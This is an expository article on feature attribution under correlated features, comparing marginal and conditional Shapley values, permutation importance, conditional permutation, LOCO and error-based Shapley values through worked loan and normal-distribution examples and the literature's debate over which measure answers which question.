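# Feature attribution under correlation: which importance measure answers which causal question

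## Why is it hard to credit a prediction to correlated features?

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, or features. A lender might use it to explain which facts about an applicant led to a refusal, and a biologist might use it to rank genes by their contribution to a prediction about a drug. Part of the demand comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) mentions both the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders owe the people they turn down. Measures include Shapley values, permutation importance and retraining without a feature. They roughly agree when features are independent. When features are correlated, as they usually are in data about people, one measure can give a feature a large share of the credit while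 another gives it none.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes an applicant who was refused a bank loan and wants to know why, and what to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank records two features of each applicant, income (X1, high or low) and home ownership (X2, yes or no), and that most high earners own their homes. The bank's model predicts a 0.90 chance of repayment for high earners and 0.70 for low earners, regardless of home ownership. How much does home ownership matter?

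If a bank's model scores loan applicants on income and ignores home ownership, changing an applicant's home-ownership entry while leaving income alone doesn't change the score. But someone who learns only that an applicant owns a home should expect a higher score, since the applicant probably earns well. Inspecting this model can't show whether home ownership would help the bank predict repayment once it has income, because that depends on the applicants. Whether buying a house would make a person more likely to repay is a separate, causal question, which a table of past loans may not be enough to answer.

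*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists five senses in which a feature can be relevant: association with the outcome, information beyond the other variables, better prediction, an effect on the fitted function's output, and a causal effect. These can coincide in simple settings, but dependence among the features is one of the things that makes them differ. The paper treats them as separate scientific questions, so none is the correct one in general.

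### Distributions, dependence and error

For present purposes a model is a function f that takes one value for each feature and returns a number. The bank's f is about as simple as a function can be. The complications come from the population of applicants, which might look like this (out of 100):

| | Owns home | Rents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Low income | 10 | 40 | 50 |
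| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution, the share of applicants with each combination of values. The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution ignoring the other features, and is named for the totals in the table's margins. Here, half of all applicants own a home. The conditional distribution of home ownership given high income uses only the top row, where 40 of 50 applicants, or 80 percent, own a home.

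Two features are independent when knowing the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. Every joint share is then the product of two marginal shares, which would put 25 applicants in each cell of the table. The actual cells hold 40 or 10, so income and home ownership are dependent. Correlation is narrower than dependence, because it measures only how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1 (0.6 in the table). It can be zero for variables that are dependent. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome Y is the product of two independent, standard normal features Z and W, plus noise. Z has no correlation with Y, because a high Z raises Y when W is positive and lowers it when W is negative. Yet the spread of Y grows with the absolute value of Z, and predicting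 Y well requires Z as well as W.

Many authors still use "correlated" and "dependent" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines "correlated" as the opposite of independent. The difficulties with attribution come from dependence, but dependent features are usually called "correlated."

Judging whether a feature improves prediction also requires a measure of error. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is squared-error loss, $(Y - f(X))^2$, averaged over the population. The best possible prediction under this loss is the mean outcome among cases with the same feature values, written $E[Y \mid X = x]$. Suppose that 90 percent of high earners and 70 percent of low earners repay, and that home ownership makes no difference among applicants with the same income. A bank with no information about applicants does best to predict 0.80 for everybody,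 which gives an average squared error of 0.16. Knowing income lowers the error to 0.15. Knowing only home ownership lowers it to 0.1564, because owners repay 86 percent of the time and renters 74 percent. Knowing both gives 0.15, the same as income alone. Home ownership therefore reduces the error by 0.0036 when used by itself, but does not reduce it at all when added to income.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen would call that 0.0036 the marginal importance of home ownership. Here "marginal" refers to the plain association between one feature and the outcome. This sense is easy to confuse with the one in "marginal Shapley value", which refers to the marginal distribution that supplies missing feature values. The marginal Shapley value does not measure association with the outcome. Papers also define this association differently. In the product example, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give Z a marginal importance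 of zero because Z alone does not reduce squared error. Raskutti and colleagues count any statistical dependence on the outcome as marginal relevance, so Z is relevant by their definition.

### One case or many, one model or the population

A local attribution concerns a single prediction, such as one applicant's score, and the input that produced that prediction is called the explained input. A global attribution concerns a model's behaviour, or a feature's usefulness, across a whole population. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the coefficient $\beta_i$ is a natural global measure and the product $\beta_i x_i$ is a natural local one.

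Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey that the local product $\beta_i x_i$ compares the applicant with an imaginary case in which the feature equals zero, and that zero often has no special meaning. In their example, a man's sex contributes 0 to his prediction if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models give identical predictions for everyone. So a local attribution always needs some other score to compare the applicant's score with.

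Importance can be measured for one case or many, and for a trained model or the population that supplied its training data. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, separate "algorithmic" importance, which belongs to one fitted predictor, from "statistical" importance, which belongs to the true relation between features and outcome. Algorithmic importance includes model reliance, which is how much a trained model's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Statistical importance depends on data structure, meaning the dependences among features and outcome in the population, regardless of which model is trained.

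When features are correlated, a model's reliance on a feature can differ greatly from what that feature adds to prediction in the population. A bank that never asks about income could train a model on the same applicants that scores owners at 0.86 and renters at 0.74. This model relies entirely on home ownership, though in the population home ownership adds no predictive information once income is known. Linear regression has an old version of this problem, called multicollinearity. Quite different sets of coefficients can predict equally well, so the split of credit between two correlated features is partly an accident of fitting.

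An attribution can describe a model faithfully and still be wrong about the population. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the total error in estimating a feature's importance in the population into two parts. The first is the gap between that importance and the feature's importance in the fitted model, which comes from the limits of the prediction method and from finite training data. The second comes from estimating importance in the fitted model on a limited test sample, and more test data shrinks only this part.

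### Observing a value and setting it

Conditional distributions describe what to expect after observing a variable, but not, in general, what would happen if someone changed it. For example, a falling barometer precedes storms because low air pressure causes both, so pushing the mercury down by hand would not cause a storm. This textbook case appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*.

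Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its distribution when something from outside forces X to equal x. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, define the do-operator using a system of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable depends on its causes. To compute the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations alone. In their illustration, the season affects both the rain and whether a garden sprinkler runs. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on can't infer either from the fact that it is running.

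An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much observing a feature can differ from setting it. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. She eats a banana on 26 percent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and has the deficiency on about 69 percent of those days, so the probability of a migraine given a banana is about 0.65. If she decides to eat a banana regardless of her condition, eating it is not evidence of a deficiency, and the probability of a migraine is its base rate of 0.26. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) sets out the limiting case, in which X and Y are both exact copies of a common cause U. Observing X = 1 then makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X = 1 leaves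 Y at its base rate.

With a predictive model, one can change either an input to the model or the real quantity that the input represents. A programmer can easily type a new income into the input field and run f again, which is a real intervention but only on a number inside a computer. Raising the applicant's actual income might also change whether she buys a house and whether she repays. Chen and colleagues make this distinction in the 2022 survey, and much of the confusion about "causal" attributions comes from missing it.

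### The Shapley formula and what it leaves open

The best-known way to share credit comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990) defines a game as a set of players N and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every coalition S, which is any subset of the players. The empty coalition has a worth of zero. The problem is to divide the worth of the whole group among its members.

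Imagine two employees whose skills overlap. Ann alone earns the firm 80, Ben alone earns it 60, and together they earn 100. If Ann arrives first she adds 80 and Ben then adds 20; if Ben arrives first he adds 60 and Ann adds 40. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives Ann 60 and Ben 40. In general, player i's share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

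where d is the number of players. The bracket is the value that i adds on joining the coalition S (economists call it the marginal contribution, which makes a third use of that word). The fraction is the share of all d! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, for instance, i arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the two coalitions with a single member precedes i in a sixth.

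This is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole group's worth. Symmetry requires equal shares for players who add the same amount to every coalition. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity (or additivity) requires a player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in each. Shapley's own list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, combines efficiency and the null player axiom into one. Hart also reports that Young later derived the same formula by replacing linearity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to the various coalitions.

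This uniqueness is the usual argument for Shapley values in machine learning, where the features are the players. But every axiom takes v as given, and a model does not come with a v, which weakens the argument. The function f requires a value for every feature, so it cannot be evaluated on "owns a home, income unknown" until an analyst chooses a rule for handling the missing income. That rule defines v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) found a range of rules in use. Researchers differ on whether to retrain the model on each subset of features or keep one model fixed, and on whether to divide up a single prediction or the model's overall fit. The axioms hold for each resulting v, but people tend to read them as guarantees about f, even though a feature that f never uses is not necessarily a null player in v.

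In the loan model, the credit given to home ownership depends on how the analyst fills in an unknown income. The model gives a high-earning homeowner a score of 0.90 against an average of 0.80, so there is 0.10 to divide. If the analyst draws the unknown income from all applicants, learning that she owns a home leaves the expected score at 0.80, and home ownership gets no credit. Rozenfeld (2024) notes in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that filling gaps this way can create impossible people, such as a child below driving age with a driver's licence. If the analyst instead draws the income from homeowners only, the expected score rises to 0.86, and the Shapley formula gives 0.07 to income and 0.03 to home ownership, even though the model does not use home ownership.

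## What do the main importance measures compute?

One rule for filling in unknown features gave the homeowner's income all 0.10 of the credit, and another gave it 0.07. Other importance measures depend on similar choices, such as whether to keep a trained model fixed or train new ones, and whether to track the model's output or its error. A small example, worked out by hand, shows how much these choices matter.

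Suppose the features X1 and X2 are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For example, X1 could be a person's income and X2 the value of her home, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The outcome is Y = X1 + ε, where ε is noise with mean 0, independent of both features. X2 has no effect on Y, but it predicts Y well because it is usually close to X1.

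Model A is f(x) = x1, the best possible predictor under squared-error loss. Model B is f(x) = (x1 + x2)/2. Its average squared error is higher than A's by 0.05, which is the mean of ((X1 − X2)/2)². The outputs of the two models have a correlation of about 0.97, so most people get similar scores from both. However, only B uses X2, which it weights as heavily as X1.

The calculations need one fact about normal variables. Among cases with X1 = x, the other feature X2 has mean 0.9x and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the same holds with the features swapped. The Shapley formula also becomes much shorter when there are only two features:

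$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The input being explained is (1, 1), a person one standard deviation above average on both features. Both models output 1 for this person and 0 on average, so the Shapley values of the two features sum to 1.

### Filling in the unknown features of one case

The marginal Shapley value uses the value function

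$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values of the explained input and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown features, drawn without regard to the known ones. In practice, an analyst takes many rows of data, overwrites the known features in each row with the explained input's values, runs the model on every row and averages the outputs. The model and the known values stay fixed throughout.

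For Model A, knowing that X1 = 1 fixes the output at 1. Knowing only that X2 = 1 leaves the expected output at 0, because the analyst still draws X1 from the whole population. So X1 gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and X2 gets 0. For Model B, knowing only that one feature equals 1 raises the expected output to 0.5, so each gets 0.5. In both models the credit matches the weights. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, compute the marginal version by default.

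The conditional Shapley value changes only the source of the unknown features, which now come from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Knowing that X2 = 1 now raises the expected value of X1, and with it Model A's expected output, to 0.9. X2 gets ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45, and X1 gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55. For Model B, knowing either feature gives an expected output of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, so each feature gets ½(0.95) + ½(0.05) = 0.5. These averages are easy to compute for normal distributions. With real data, the analyst has to estimate a conditional distribution for every subset of features, and Chen and colleagues point out that few rows, or none, may match the known values exactly.

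According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the marginal and conditional versions coincide only when the features are independent. Model B at (1, 1) is an exception because its symmetry forces an even split under either rule. At (1, 0), the marginal values are (0.5, 0) and the conditional values are (0.725, −0.225). X2 gets negative conditional credit because the expected output given X1 = 1 is 0.95, and learning that X2 is average lowers it to 0.5.

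Ablation to the mean is simpler. The analyst sets one feature to its population mean, leaves the rest of the explained input alone and records how far the output falls:

$$f(x) - f(\bar x_j, x_{-j}),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the mean of feature j and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. The model stays fixed and nothing is random. Setting X1 to 0 lowers Model A's output by 1 and Model B's by 0.5. Setting X2 to 0 lowers A's output by nothing and B's by 0.5. These numbers equal the marginal Shapley values, as they do for any linear model.

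Mean-replacement scores and Shapley values stop matching when features interact. Suppose f(x) = x1x2 and both features have mean 0. Replacing either feature with its mean takes the output at (1, 1) from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. A Shapley value that uses the same means as replacements, which Chen and colleagues call a baseline Shapley value, gives each feature 0.5. The marginal Shapley value is the average of many baseline Shapley values, each using a row of the data as its baseline. Using a single mean takes less computation, but the mean may not describe any real person. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sex variable whose mean is half male and half female. A feature that equals its mean also gets a score of zero, however heavily the model weights it.

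### Shuffling and redrawing a feature

Permutation importance is a global measure of error, so it has no explained input. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. The analyst records a trained model's average error on a data set, shuffles one feature's column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and runs the same model again. The score is the rise in error:

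$$E\bigl[(Y - f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - f(X))^2\bigr],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ has the same marginal distribution as X_j but is independent of the outcome and of the other features. A single shuffle is partly luck. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, remove the luck by averaging over all pairs of cases.

Before the shuffle, Model A's error is the variance of the noise. After it, the model predicts with another person's X1, which adds 2 to the error because the squared difference between two independent standard normal values averages 2. So X1 scores 2, and X2, which the model doesn't use, scores 0. The score for X1 is twice its variance because the prediction loses its information about the person and also gains the other person's random variation. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that in linear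 models fitted by least squares, a feature's expected score is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of its correlation with other features.

That result does not cover Model B, which is not the least-squares fit. It would give each feature 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for any linear model with weights b1 and b2, and the score of X1 is

$$2b_1\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_1) - b_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)\bigr].$$

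Y has a covariance of 1 with X1 and 0.9 with X2. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.55 for X1 and 2 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.45 for X2. X1 scores higher despite the equal weights because it has a higher covariance with Y, so shuffling it increases the prediction error more. In a flexible model, such as a random forest, shuffling can distort the score further by creating combinations of values that were rare in training.

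Fisher and colleagues divide the shuffled error by the original error instead of subtracting, and call the ratio "model reliance", a narrower use of the phrase than the general one. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling does not change the error. The ratio depends on how noisy the outcome is. If ε has variance 1, Model A's ratio for X1 is 3, but if the variance is 0.01, the ratio is 201. Subtraction gives 2 in both cases.

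The same idea applies to ablation if the analyst measures the change in error rather than in a single output. Setting X1 to its mean raises Model A's error by 1, half as much as shuffling does, because a constant adds no random variation. For Model B, the increases are 0.30 and 0.20.

Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula as permutation importance, but draws the replacement values from the feature's distribution given the other features. Fisher and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth. Shuffling wealth only among people of the same age preserves the link between age and wealth, so any rise in error comes from information in wealth that age doesn't provide. Because exact matches are rare with continuous features, one remedy they suggest is to predict each person's X1 from X2, shuffle only the prediction errors, and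 add them back. In the running example, a person's new X1 would be 0.9 times her own X2 plus another person's prediction error.

For Model A, the original and redrawn X1 have the same mean given X2, and their deviations from that mean each have variance 0.19. Redrawing X1 therefore raises the error by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, while redrawing X2 does not change it.

For Model B, the redraw preserves the joint distribution of the features, so B's outputs are as spread out as before. The error can therefore change only if the outputs covary less with the outcome. The score is twice the feature's weight times its covariance with the outcome among people who match on the other feature. For X1, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.19. For X2, it is 0 because the outcome varies only with the noise among people with the same X1.

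*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), gives the general result that if a feature's conditional permutation score is nonzero, the feature and the outcome are dependent given the other features. This holds for any model, however poor, so X2 would have scored zero here whatever the model's weights.

### Training new models

Leave one covariate out, or LOCO, discards a feature and trains again without it. Its score is the increase in error from the model with every feature to the model with one fewer. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the population version with the best possible predictors, $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ for all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ for all but feature j:

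$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\bigl[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - \mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

This measure compares the best predictor that uses both features with the best predictor that omits one, keeping the population and feature values fixed. With both features, the best predictor is X1, and its error is the noise variance. Without X1, the best predictor is 0.9 times X2, which adds 0.19 to the error. Omitting X2 does not change the error. The scores are therefore (0.19, 0), and they do not depend on Model A or Model B.

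Hooker and Mentch show that for least-squares linear models, the conditional permutation score is about twice the LOCO score. Here, Model A's conditional permutation score is 0.38 and the LOCO score is 0.19. The scores differ because a retrained model replaces the missing X1 with its expected value given X2, while conditional permutation replaces it with a random draw from its distribution given X2, which adds another 0.19 of variance.

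In practice, LOCO scores depend on the training method, because they compare the models it produces. Suppose that a bank's method had produced Model B, and that its retrained models happened to be the best possible ones. The scores would be 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14 for X1 and 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 for X2. The negative score would mean only that B was a slightly poor fit to begin with. Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models cannot show how much either one relies on a feature, and they call the comparison a measure of the algorithm's reliance. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package for these measures, likewise treats the learning algorithm as a separate target from the trained model and the population.

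LOCO considers a feature only as the last one to arrive. A Shapley value computed on predictive error considers every order of arrival, and its value function is the reduction in error that the best predictor achieves with the features in S:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[(Y - E[Y])^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - E[Y \mid X_S])^2\bigr].$$

The analyst trains a model on each subset of features, measures how much each model improves on a constant prediction, and puts the improvements into the Shapley formula. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so in practice analysts sample them. In the example, X1 alone reduces the error by 1, X2 alone by 0.9² = 0.81, and both together by 1. X1 gets ½(1) + ½(1 − 0.81) = 0.595, and X2 gets ½(0.81) + ½(0) = 0.405. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe this Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO scores over smaller models. For X2, it averages the 0.81 that X2 contributes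 alone and the 0 that it adds after X1.

All of the 0.81 is information that X1 also contains, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the two features. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) derives the same even split of the correlation effect for linear models with two normal inputs. If the correlation is ρ, X2 gets ρ²/2, which approaches half of the total as the features become copies of each other. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) also finds that the shares move steadily towards one half in the normal case. When the output is the exponential of a weighted sum, however, a feature's share can first rise with correlation and then fall sharply to one half.

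A feature can have a LOCO score of zero and still get substantial Shapley credit. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates this with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and only X3 influences the outcome directly. X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known, but they help when it is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that crediting such a proxy is not an error, since this version of the Shapley value is meant to divide up the information that features share.

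Some error-based Shapley values avoid retraining. SAGE keeps one trained model and averages its outputs over the missing features. If the analyst draws those features from their conditional distribution, SAGE gives (0.595, 0.405) for Model A and (0.57, 0.38) for Model B. The total for B is smaller because B predicts a little less well. Gnasso's version compares the averaged outputs with the model's full output rather than with the outcome, and gives (0.595, 0.405) for Model A and (0.475, 0.475) for Model B. These two calculations and the one that retrains the model agree for A, which is the best predictor, but they give three different answers for B, any of which could be called "Shapley importance".

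### The scores side by side

Each pair in the table gives the scores of X1 and X2, in that order, at a correlation of 0.9. The first three measures apply to the input (1, 1), and the others to the whole population.

| Measure | What stays fixed | What changes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | Model, known features | Unknown features, drawn from their marginal distribution | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
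| Conditional Shapley value | Model, known features | Unknown features, drawn given the known ones | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Ablation to the mean | Model, other features | One feature, set to its mean | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Permutation importance | Model, other features | One feature, shuffled | (2, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Conditional permutation importance | Model, other features | One feature, redrawn given the others | (0.38, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
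| LOCO | Population | Model, retrained without one feature | (0.19, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
| Error-based Shapley value with retraining | Population | Model, retrained on every subset | (0.595, 0.405) | (0.595, 0.405) |

LOCO and the retrained Shapley value do not distinguish model A from model B, because they are calculated without using either model. Conditional Shapley values do use the trained model, but they barely separate the two. At the input (1, 1), X1's conditional credit differs by 0.05 between the models, while its marginal credit differs by 0.5. The contrast is smaller across the whole population, where the typical (root-mean-square) difference is about 0.12 for conditional credit and 0.5 for marginal credit.

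Conditional credit depends on a model only through its average output given the known features. Someone who knows X1 expects an output of x1 from Model A and 0.95x1 from Model B. Someone who knows X2 expects 0.9x2 from A and 0.95x2 from B. These averages are close because the models give nearly the same output for most people. The credits differ much more for people with very rare combinations of features, such as X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, where the conditional values are (1.45, −0.45) under A and (0.95, −0.95) under B. An auditor who saw only the scores for a typical applicant, 0.55 and 0.45, would have little basis for saying whether the model used X2 at all.

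Conditional permutation importance can mislead in the opposite direction. It gives X2 a score of exactly zero in Model B, even though B puts half its weight on X2. Redrawing X2 changes B's predictions by about 0.31 for a typical person. Some predictions get better and others get worse, but the average error stays the same because the new X2 is as informative about the outcome as the old one. The zero correctly reflects that X2 adds no information about Y beyond what X1 provides. But an error in a person's recorded X2 would change Model B's prediction for her, and the pair (0.19, 0) does not show this.

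### When the features are independent

When the correlation is 0, marginal and conditional draws have the same distribution. For Model A, every measure then ranks X1 first and gives X2 a score of 0. However, X1 scores 2 on both permutation measures and 1 on all the others, because replacing a feature with a random draw adds variance that using a mean or retraining the model does not. Scores of 2 and 1 from different methods can therefore reflect the same dependence on a feature.

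For model B, the rankings still disagree even though the features are now independent. Its marginal and conditional Shapley values are both (0.5, 0.5), and its scores from ablation at the input are (1, 1). Both permutation measures, LOCO and the retrained Shapley value give (1, 0). The rankings differ because half of B's output comes from X2, which is unrelated to the outcome. Measures based on output include X2's influence, while measures based on error give X2 a score of zero because it doesn't help predict the outcome. Setting X2 to its mean would even lower B's average squared error by 0.25.

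Even the measures defined by best possible predictors can disagree when the features are independent. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen find that marginal importance, LOCO and the error-based Shapley value coincide only in very special cases, such as when the features are independent and their effects on the outcome add up. The running example meets both conditions at a correlation of 0. Their earlier example, in which the outcome is the product of two features plus noise, does not meet the second. Neither feature reduces the error alone, but each reduces it by 1 once the other is known, so LOCO gives each feature 1 and the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

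## Should missing features be filled in from the marginal or the conditional distribution?

Most programs that compute Shapley values for machine learning descend from SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented as a common framework for six existing attribution methods. The paper defines the value of a set of known features as the model's expected output given those features, which is the conditional value function. Because that expectation is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee proposed assuming that the features are independent, which lets an analyst fill in the unknown features from random rows of the data. Their program Kernel SHAP makes this assumption, so on correlated data it returns marginal Shapley values instead of the conditional ones they defined.

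Some researchers who noticed the mismatch between the definition and the shortcut kept the definition and looked for better ways to compute it. Others thought the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The case against conditional values starts from a tiny example, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work out in a few lines. X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X2 is always an exact copy of X1, and the model is f(x) = x1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 1/2. Someone who learns x2 also learns x1, so v({2}) = x1. Someone who already has x1 gains nothing from x2. The conditional Shapley value of X2 is therefore

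$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(x_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(x_1 - x_1\bigr) = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac14 .$$

When both features equal 1, the conditional rule gives X1 and X2 1/4 each, even though the model doesn't use X2. Under the marginal rule, fixing X2 at 1 leaves the expected output at 1/2, so X2 gets 0 and X1 gets 1/2.

The null player axiom covers only v, so Sundararajan and Najmi propose one for the model, which they call Dummy. It requires zero credit for any feature that cannot change the output of f. Marginal values meet this requirement, but conditional values don't. They tested this on the records of 442 diabetes patients, using a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. Only three of the ten features received a nonzero weight, but the conditional values gave credit to all ten. They warn that in a fairness audit, such credit could convince someone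 that a model uses a protected attribute when it does not.

Conditional credit can even move in the wrong direction, so that someone who saw only the credits would think a feature lowers the output when it raises it. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = 100x + y and a population in which the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. For a case with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101. Yet the conditional credit for y falls from about 16 to about −8, because x is always 1 when y = 0 but is 0 in half the cases where y = 1.

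Janzing and colleagues add a causal argument, which depends on separating an applicant's real features from the numbers that go into the program. In their causal diagram, each real feature determines its own input, and the inputs together determine the output. The real features may influence one another in any way, but no arrow runs from one input to another. When the analyst sets the inputs in S, the arrows into those inputs disappear, and the remaining inputs keep the joint distribution they had before. So

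$$E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The calculation requires no knowledge of how income affects home ownership. It does require the separation of inputs from the world, which some causal researchers reject.

Janzing and colleagues credit the main idea to Datta, Sen and Zick, whose 2016 method, Quantitative Input Influence, simulated interventions on a model's inputs. That method draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features, whereas the marginal Shapley value copies them together from one row of data. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with f = x1x2 and two features that are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. Drawing the features together gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25, so even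 the total credit differs.

Numerical evidence also favors marginal values, but it is weak. Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on linear models, using simulated normal features and 10,299 records from smartphone sensors. They treated a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the correct attribution, and marginal values came closer to it. But in a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so a defender of conditional values would not accept it as the standard.

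Rozenfeld makes a different causal objection. He shows that with two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two attributions, one that assumes X1 influences X2 and one that assumes X2 influences X1. For Model A of the running example, which uses only X1, the first assumption gives credits of (1, 0) at the input (1, 1) and the second gives (0.1, 0.9), so the conditional values are (0.55, 0.45). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that analysts should avoid them. The algebra is right, but the objection applies only if someone reads the values as effects, because an expensive home can suggest a high score whichever way the influence runs.

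### Inputs that could not exist

The reading of conditional values as statements about what one can infer comes from Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), who set out to correct Kernel SHAP in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They point out that the conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's output, under squared error, for someone who knows only the features in S. Suppose someone knows only that X2 = 1 and has to guess the output of Model A. The marginal rule's guess of 0 has an average squared error of 1, while the conditional rule's guess of 0.9 has an error of 0.19. Aas and colleagues warn that explanations which assume independence can be badly wrong even for a linear model. They also suggest reporting one summed value for each group of strongly dependent features. This would avoid the dispute in the running example, where the two features together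 get 1 under either rule.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest case for conditional values. The "manifold" is the region where real cases lie. Marginal averaging keeps the known features of one case and fills in the rest from another. With images of handwritten digits, this produces a jumble of pixels that resembles no digit, and the model's output then depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

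Frye and colleagues also question whether a model's formula is worth explaining. When features constrain one another, many formulas give the same output for every real case. In the example with the copied feature, f = x1, g = x2 and h = 2x1 − x2 are three such formulas. At the input (1, 1), their marginal values are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1, −1/2), while the conditional values are (1/4, 1/4) for all three. On this view, the marginal values that Janzing and colleagues prefer depend on an arbitrary choice among these formulas.

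This matters for audits. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from 13 census features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when the entry for sex was flipped. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values of the two networks remained similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal values can hide a model's bias.

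The zero correctly reflects that flipping the entry for sex no longer affects the output, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that men and women get similar predictions. However, the experiment doesn't prove that the altered network reconstructs sex from the other features. If sex had only a small direct effect in the original network, removing that effect would have left most predictions unchanged. Conditional credit for sex shows only that the outputs are associated with sex when the other features vary as they do in the population. Sex would also get conditional credit in a model that scored people on years of experience, if men and women differed in experience.

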